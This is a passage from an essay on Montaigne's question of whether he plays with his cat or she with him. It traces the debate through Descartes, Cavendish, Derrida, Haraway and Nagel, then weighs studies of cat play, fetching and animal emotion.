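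The qualification about the bodily organ makes the evidence less clear, because Descartes may have meant only the physical side of sensation, the movement in the nerves. His wider philosophy supports this reading. It divides everything into minds, which think, and bodies, which only take up space and move, so it cannot account for a joy that belongs to no mind. Cottingham admits this, and thinks Descartes never quite cleared up the confusion. If the cat's joy is only a movement of her blood and nerves, she has no pastime, and Montaigne's question about who gets more out of the game cannot arise. Descartes told More that his view was "not as hard on animals as it is kind to human beings", since it cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals.

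### Cavendish on other creatures' knowledge

According to Cohen, people attacked and defended the idea of the animal-machine throughout the seventeenth century and part of the eighteenth. One opponent was Newcastle's wife, Margaret Cavendish (1623–1673), a philosopher, playwright and poet. She had no formal education, but Project Vox's *Cavendish (1623-1673)* recounts that she had the chance to meet Descartes, Hobbes and More through her husband's circle.

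Margaret Cavendish published a reply to Descartes's language test in 1664, long after his death. She thought the argument very weak. People who talk a great deal are seldom the wisest, she wrote, so speech is an odd proof of superiority. She also believed that each part of the human body has its own sense and knowledge, though the parts cannot talk to each other. She argued that different kinds of creatures could likewise have their own knowledge without being able to talk to each other. Animals may lack our speech and mathematics, but their perceptions may still be as wise as ours in their own way.

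Montaigne had said that people understand animals no better than animals understand people. Cavendish, in *Of the Knowledge of Man* (1666), explains why and extends the point to every kind of creature. She says that other creatures have as much knowledge as man, but that their knowledge differs because their natures and shapes differ, and that this difference "causes an ignorance of each other's knowledge".

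She could do this because she believed that matter itself senses, reasons and moves by its own power, so the oysters and sponges did not trouble her. Descartes expected his reader to find a thinking oyster absurd, but Cavendish could grant the oyster whatever knowledge suits it without giving it an immortal soul. Few people will accept her view of matter, which implies that even their heels know things, but her objection to the language test doesn't depend on it. Human speech is good evidence of human thought, but a creature with another kind of knowledge might show it in another way, or in no way that we could recognise. Silence alone is therefore a poor reason to deny such knowledge, though this argument gives us no reason to believe in it.

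### Derrida's cat

In July 1997 the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (1930–2004) gave a ten-hour address on animals at a conference in Cerisy-la-Salle, in Normandy. The first part appeared in English as *The Animal That Therefore I Am (More to Follow)* (2002). The title plays on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and on the French *je suis*, which means both "I am" and "I follow".

Derrida begins with his cat seeing him naked. He feels ashamed, and then ashamed of being ashamed in front of a cat. People commonly suppose that animals are naked without knowing it and that only humans can be naked in the full sense, so he wonders which he resembles at that moment. He insists that the cat is real, "truly, believe me, a little cat", and not a literary symbol.

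Derrida says his cat is not Montaigne's either, but he stops to quote the passage about Montaigne's cat, including the sentences from the 1595 edition. He calls the Apology "one of the greatest pre- or anti-Cartesian texts on the animal". He is most interested in its remark about dogs, that we speak to them in many ways, "and they answer us". Derrida points out that Descartes never denied that animals make signs, but did deny that they *respond*, which Montaigne had granted.

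In this contrast, an animal reacts when a stimulus sets off its behavior, as the sight of its mistress does for Descartes's magpie, and responds when it answers somebody. Derrida illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's Alice, who complains that one cannot hold a conversation with kittens because they purr whatever one says to them. She wishes they would purr for "yes" and mew for "no". Derrida calls this very Cartesian, then asks how Alice can be so sure of telling "yes" from "no" when a human speaks. For Derrida, the question is whether we know what responding is before we deny that animals can do it.

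Montaigne had argued in much the same way, taking a failing that people find in animals and asking whether people are free of it. Derrida's argument has the same limit as Montaigne's. Some human answers may be little more than reactions, but it doesn't follow that a purr is an answer. Descartes could also say that he had given a usable sign of a response, words that fit what somebody has just said, and that Derrida's opening pages offer nothing as definite.

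Derrida's larger complaint is that philosophers since Descartes have written as if no animal had ever looked at them, treating the animal as "something seen and not seeing". He names Descartes, Kant, Heidegger, Lacan and Levinas, but not Montaigne, who had imagined his cat amusing herself with him. Derrida takes from Montaigne the focus on a particular cat, the reversal of the point of view and the mockery of human confidence.

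Montaigne and his cat play together, and either can start or stop, whereas Derrida stands still while his cat looks at him, and he describes his nakedness as passive. Derrida also doesn't ask which of the two gets more out of the encounter, as Montaigne did. He finds his cat much stranger than Montaigne found his. He quotes Montaigne's description of the animals as our "fellows and companions", but does not feel entitled to call his cat "my fellow, even less my brother", and he finds her gaze "uninterpretable, unreadable". Montaigne's doubt was about rank, while Derrida's is about what is in the cat's mind, which in this respect puts him closer to the Descartes who wrote to More than to Montaigne.

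Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist before turning to the history and philosophy of science, objected to this in *When Species Meet* (2008). She credits Derrida with seeing that real animals look back at people, but says he then became absorbed in his own shame and never grew curious about what the cat might be doing, feeling or offering him that morning. She adds that he did not consult people who study animals by living and working among them, who might have taught him something.

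In Derrida's defence, his subject was what philosophers have written about animals, and he had reason to be wary of speaking for the cat, since Montaigne was attacking the habit of assigning faculties to animals as we see fit. Derrida also noticed more than Haraway's complaint suggests. He reports that the cat follows him into the bathroom every morning, wanting her breakfast, but changes her mind as soon as she sees him naked and demands to leave, "asking me clearly to open the door".

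Haraway is still right about what Derrida does next, because within a few lines he drops the breakfast and the door and goes back to classifying philosophers. Yet this scene is the nearest he comes to Montaigne's game. The cat starts something and then refuses to continue, and Derrida refuses in his turn, because he says he is "resolved to make her wait".

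## What can be found out about the cat's side

Haraway thought that people who live and work among animals could have taught Derrida something about his cat. They can help with Montaigne's cat too, but "who is playing with whom?" is too loose a question to ask them because it combines three: who starts and stops the game, whether the cat treats it as play, and what it is like for her.

Suppose a person trails a ribbon across the carpet, and the cat strikes at it, pauses and walks off. Anyone watching can see that it was the cat who stopped. It is harder to tell whether she was playing, and harder still to tell what she felt.

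### Who starts and who stops

Turner (2021), in *The Mechanics of Social Interactions Between Cats and Their Owners*, reviews observational studies of cats and people, many of them done in ordinary homes. In one, his team visited 158 households on three consecutive days and noted each time the cat or the woman of the house tried to make contact by approaching or calling to the other. They also recorded whether the other accepted and how long the two then spent together.

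The better a woman was at starting contact with her cat, the less total time they spent in contact. Pairs spent more time in contact when the cat had started a larger share of it. Turner concludes that the cat determines how long an interaction lasts, which goes a little beyond his figures. A cat who likes company will probably both start more contact and stay longer, so this liking could explain the pattern even if the cat didn't control how long interactions lasted.

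Turner's finding about refusals is closer to Montaigne's remark that he and his cat each have their hour to begin or refuse. In the households Turner studied, women who usually accepted their cats' approaches had cats who usually accepted theirs, and cats whose approaches went unanswered tended not to answer the women's.

Turner also reports a study by Claudia Mertens, who watched 72 cats and 162 people in 51 households for 504 hours. The people did more than the cats to close the distance, but they stayed close for longer when the cat had approached the person. Both studies cover contact of every kind, including stroking, so they are only indirect evidence about play with a ribbon.

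To study play itself, researchers have relied more on owners' reports. In *Fetching felines*, Forman, Renner and Leavens (2023) surveyed 924 owners about 1,154 cats that fetch, asking who usually starts a session and who usually ends it.

| | Usually starts | Usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| The cat | 47.9% | 58.5% |
| The owner | 21.6% | 21.5% |
| About equal | 30.5% | 20.0% |

Cats that usually started the game played a median of ten sessions a month, compared with four for cats whose owners usually started it. The latest session had a median of eight retrievals where the owner usually ended the game, and five where the cat usually did. Forman and her co-authors suggest that some owners have to stop the game because the cat would otherwise go on for a very long time.

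These figures may be skewed, because the survey went out on social media and included only owners of cats that fetch, who may enjoy describing their cat as the one in charge. About a quarter of the cats were past pets, so some answers rely on old memories. It is also often unclear what counts as starting a game. One owner was opening a newspaper when the rubber band flew down the hallway. The cat, Waldo, chased it and dropped it at the owner's feet, the owner shot it again, and Waldo brought it back. Either of them could be said to have started the game, and Forman and colleagues admit that their questions could not establish who had first shown an interest.

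In the survey, 94.4% of the cats fetched without training, but this probably means only that their owners did not intend to train them. In Science News Explores' *Cats play fetch*, Turner points out that when you toss a toy the cat has left at your feet, you reward her with time and attention. He thinks that cats and owners teach each other. One owner in the survey had learned that her cat would fetch pom-poms of only one size.

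*Making fetch happen* (Delgado, Stella and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how common such cats are, because it used a general questionnaire on cat behaviour that owners of 8,224 cats had filled in. Of these cats, 40.9% fetched at least sometimes, and 39.3% at least sometimes brought people toys to start a game. It is therefore not unusual for a cat to invite a person to play, though most cats seldom or never do so by bringing a toy.

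Henning, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,591 owners for *Cats just want to have fun* and found that owners rated their relationship with the cat more highly when both owner and cat started play. But the same person reported both who started play and how good the relationship was, and an owner who is fond of a cat may be quicker to notice her invitations.

Direct observation avoids some of these problems. *Cats in a Cat Café* (Hirsch, Navarro Rivero and Andersson, 2025) reports on 27 cats in a Stockholm café where customers could visit cats awaiting adoption. One observer watched them for 227 hours over 70 days. The house rules forbade customers to hold or follow a cat or make it stay, so the cats were unusually free to refuse. For 44.4% of the observation time the cats and people did not interact at all, and when the café was crowded the cats favoured high shelves and a room that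 customers could not enter. However, the customers were strangers to the cats, and the cats may have used the shelves because they liked them rather than to avoid people.

Montaigne's remark that his cat has her hour to begin or refuse is the best supported of all he says about her. It doesn't establish whether he is her pastime, because she could choose when to begin or refuse without finding him amusing.

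### Whether she is playing

In January 1952 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson went to a San Francisco zoo to look for evidence that animals recognise their own signals as signals. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he describes seeing two young monkeys do things that were similar to fighting but not the same. He could tell it was not a fight, and evidently the monkeys could too. He reasoned that they must be exchanging some signal that means "this is play". He called this metacommunication, a message about how to take other messages.

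A playful nip stands for a bite but does not mean an attack, as a bite would. Bateson noticed that this comes close to a logical paradox, because the nip both refers to fighting and cancels the reference. This did not trouble him, since he saw no reason to expect mammals to meet a logician's standards. He also thought that one player could mistake a pretended blow for a real one.

His inference is open to doubt, since two animals might hold back their bites simply because they are not angry, without signalling anything about the bites. The evidence for play signals in cats is thin. Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues reviewed the research on play between cats in *Are These Cats Playing?* (2021). They found that several writers describe a "play face", with the mouth slightly open and the ears relaxed, but they know of no scientific observation that has established it as a play signal in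 domestic cats. A raised tail signals friendliness when cats meet, but nobody has properly tested whether it also means "this is play".

Owners are not always sure whether a cat is playing. In the survey by Henning and colleagues, 40.2% of owners reported aggression during play as a frequent problem. Some of those cats may have been angry. Others may have bitten gently by a cat's standards, or treated a moving hand as prey.

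The cat gives no obvious signal that she is playing. If she is treating the ribbon as a mouse, she has no reason to give one, because a hunter does not signal to its prey that an attack is only play. Bateson's idea would be more useful if she attacked the hand holding the ribbon. If she struck the hand with her claws retracted and the ribbon with her claws out, that would be some evidence that she distinguishes a partner from a thing.

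Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, proposed a different approach that does not depend on signals. He offered five criteria, and behaviour counts as play only if it meets each of them in at least one respect. The ribbon game does fairly well:

1. *The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it occurs.* Striking a ribbon gets the cat nothing to eat.
2. *It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake.* Nobody made her strike, and nobody stopped her leaving.
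3. *It differs in form or timing from the serious version.* This is less clear. She may strike a ribbon much as she would strike a mouse, but she leaves without trying to kill it.
4. *The animal repeats it during some part of its life, in a similar but not rigid form.* One evening cannot settle this, though her owner probably can.
5. *It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free from stress.* It helps to know whether she has had supper.

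Pleasure is only one of several ways to meet the second criterion, so an observer can call the game play without first deciding what the cat feels. The criteria also help to distinguish play from hunting for food, but they don't distinguish play with a person from hunting practice on a moving object, because hunting practice can be play too.

Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues call it mutual social play when two cats wrestle and take turns, both willingly. When one cat stalks and pounces on another who doesn't want to take part, they say that she is treating the other cat as an object or as prey. They add that hungry cats will take on larger toys than usual, which suggests that playing with objects and hunting are closely related. Some researchers go further and think that a cat who seems to play with live prey is really hunting, but hesitates for fear of being hurt, though this explains play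 with a rat better than play with a ribbon.

This distinction was drawn for cats with other cats, but it can also be applied to cats with people. If the cat watches the ribbon and never looks up at the person, she is playing with the ribbon, and the person is only making it move. Montaigne, who mentions no toy, did not consider this possibility.

A researcher could test whether the cat is playing with the person or only with the ribbon by having a machine pull the ribbon in the same way, or by letting it go slack to see whether the cat turns to the person. The same question arises with wand toys, which have a lure on a stick. *Feline management practices and resource provision in the UK*, a survey of 565 owners, suggests that cats may tire of wand toys less easily than of other toys because a person has to keep them moving. That could be because cats like the company or because they like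 the movement.

The survey by Delgado and colleagues gives little support to the idea that fetching is mostly hunting or the idea that it is mostly friendship, although it seems more sociable because the cat has to bring the toy back to somebody. Delgado and colleagues describe it as taking turns, with each side needing the other's attention. In their data, cats that fetched were mainly active and playful (a correlation of 0.48). Fetching was only weakly related to predatory behaviour (0.17) and to sociability with people (0.12). Squaring those last two figures gives the share of the variation they account for, about 3% and 1.5%.

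Some details in the owners' accounts are more suggestive. Forman and colleagues heard of cats that would fetch only for certain members of the household. The person may matter to these cats, or may just throw better. Other cats dropped the toy a little further from the owner each time. They may have been losing interest, or they may have been changing the game. Bateson thought that kittens change the rules of a game as they play it, unlike people playing cards, who follow fixed rules.

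### What it is like for her

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal, for the animal itself. He assumed that bats are conscious. Many bats navigate by making high-pitched cries and listening to the echoes, and Nagel saw no reason to think that this feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

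A person can try to imagine being a bat by picturing themselves with webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down all day. Nagel argued that this shows only what it would be like *for that person* to behave as a bat does. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, and we have only human experience to draw on when we try to imagine that.

In Nagel's view, more science does not obviously help. Scientists usually understand a thing better by setting aside how it appears from any particular point of view. A creature without eyes could learn what lightning is, because lightning is more than how it looks to us. But an experience just is how things are from some point of view, so a description that omits the point of view seems to omit the experience. Nagel concluded that we do not yet understand how minds could be physical, not that they are more than physical.

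Nagel's reason for thinking that animal minds are hard to know does not depend on animals' inability to speak, whereas Descartes's doubts largely did. By Nagel's argument, a person can get down on the carpet and chase the ribbon without learning what the chase is like for a creature with whiskers and a cat's hearing. But he allowed that we can ascribe general kinds of experience, such as pain, fear and hunger, from an animal's body and behaviour. He also thought that we understand another point of view better the more it resembles our own, and a cat is more like us than a bat is.

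Scientists who study animal emotion are working on a question Montaigne left open. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues concede that nobody can measure a cat's emotion directly, but they think an observer can infer it, with more or less confidence, by combining several kinds of evidence. What happens before and after an action suggests the cat's goal. Signs of arousal, the signals she gives and what she seems inclined to do next suggest her emotion. The inference remains a hypothesis that further evidence can overturn.

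If the cat with the ribbon walked off because she was bored, a new toy should bring her back. If she was frustrated at never catching the ribbon, she should stay longer once the person lets her catch it. If she was tired, neither should make much difference. None of these tests can show directly what she felt, but several of them together could make one explanation much more likely than the others. Her owner could also see what happens when the games stop. In the survey by Henning and colleagues, 468 owners said that their cats behaved differently when they had not played for a while, most often by seeking more attention.

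Neuroscientists add evidence from the brain, though the best of it comes from rats. Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found that young rats chirp, at a pitch too high for people to hear, when they play together and when a person tickles them. The rats come back for more tickling. In later work, Burgdorf and others found that rats would work for electrical stimulation of the parts of the brain where it sets off these chirps. The rats' behaviour, calls and brains all suggest that they enjoy playing.

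Panksepp thought that mammals share several emotional systems. The one he called PLAY is active in rough-and-tumble games, and another, SEEKING, drives an animal to explore and pursue things. Gajdoš Kmecová and her co-authors put games with objects under SEEKING and regard them as pleasurable too. On their account, the cat may well enjoy playing with the ribbon even if the person matters to it only as the source of the ribbon's movement.

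Evidence from the brain supports a better argument than Montaigne's rule that like effects imply like faculties, because it lets researchers check whether similar actions have similar causes. The example of the dog at the crossroads had already shown the rule's weakness. But the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has objected that a brain circuit can drive behaviour without producing a feeling. People's bodies sometimes react to a threatening picture shown too briefly for them to report seeing it. Descartes made a similar point with his example of sleepwalkers.

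LeDoux's objection shows that no single sign is conclusive, but it is less persuasive against many signs together in an animal whose brain resembles ours in the relevant parts. It would be odd if evolution had kept the circuits, the behaviour and the effort to get more in both cats and people, but added the enjoyment only in people. Nagel could accept all of this, because it concerns whether a cat feels enjoyment, not what that enjoyment is like for the cat.

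### How Montaigne's cat came to stand for Nagel's question

Nigel Warburton explicitly connects Montaigne with Nagel in an *Everyday philosophy* column for The New World, written during the 2024 US election campaign, when Donald Trump was alleging that immigrants in Ohio ate people's pets. Warburton quotes Montaigne's question in full and, citing Nagel, credits him with recognising that there is something it is like to be a cat. He adds that some of a cat's desires and dislikes are "opaque to us and perhaps always will be".

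Montaigne would probably have agreed with both statements, but in his sentence about the cat he assumes she has a point of view and asks a different question. Warburton moves from the statements to Montaigne's question within a few lines.

Other writers change the sentence itself. Saul Frampton took the title of his 2011 book on Montaigne from the familiar paraphrase, "how do I know she is not playing with me?" The paraphrase drops Montaigne's comparison, and "how do I know" makes the sentence sound like a problem about other minds. Fontana (2011), reviewing the book in *When I am playing with my cat*, quotes the sentence in the same form. She admires its "unexpected shift of viewpoints" and its air of domestic comfort, but complains that Frampton picks topics likely to appeal to modern readers. Such selection may help to explain why this sentence is much better known than the praying elephants.

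Montaigne's question of who is playing with whom is very different from Nagel's question of what it is like to be another creature. Two people playing chess each know roughly what it is like to be the other, yet one may be playing mainly to humour the other, and neither may be sure which. The comparison is harder with a cat, since nobody has a common scale for her amusement and ours. But even a complete account of how a ribbon looks and feels to her would not settle who is playing with whom.

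Behaviour offers some clues to the cat's side, such as who asks for the game more often and who gives up first. The evidence is mixed, because owners surveyed by Forman and colleagues reported that their cats more often started the game and also more often ended it. The endings are also hard to interpret, since a cat who walks away from the ribbon after two minutes may still have enjoyed the game more than the person did.
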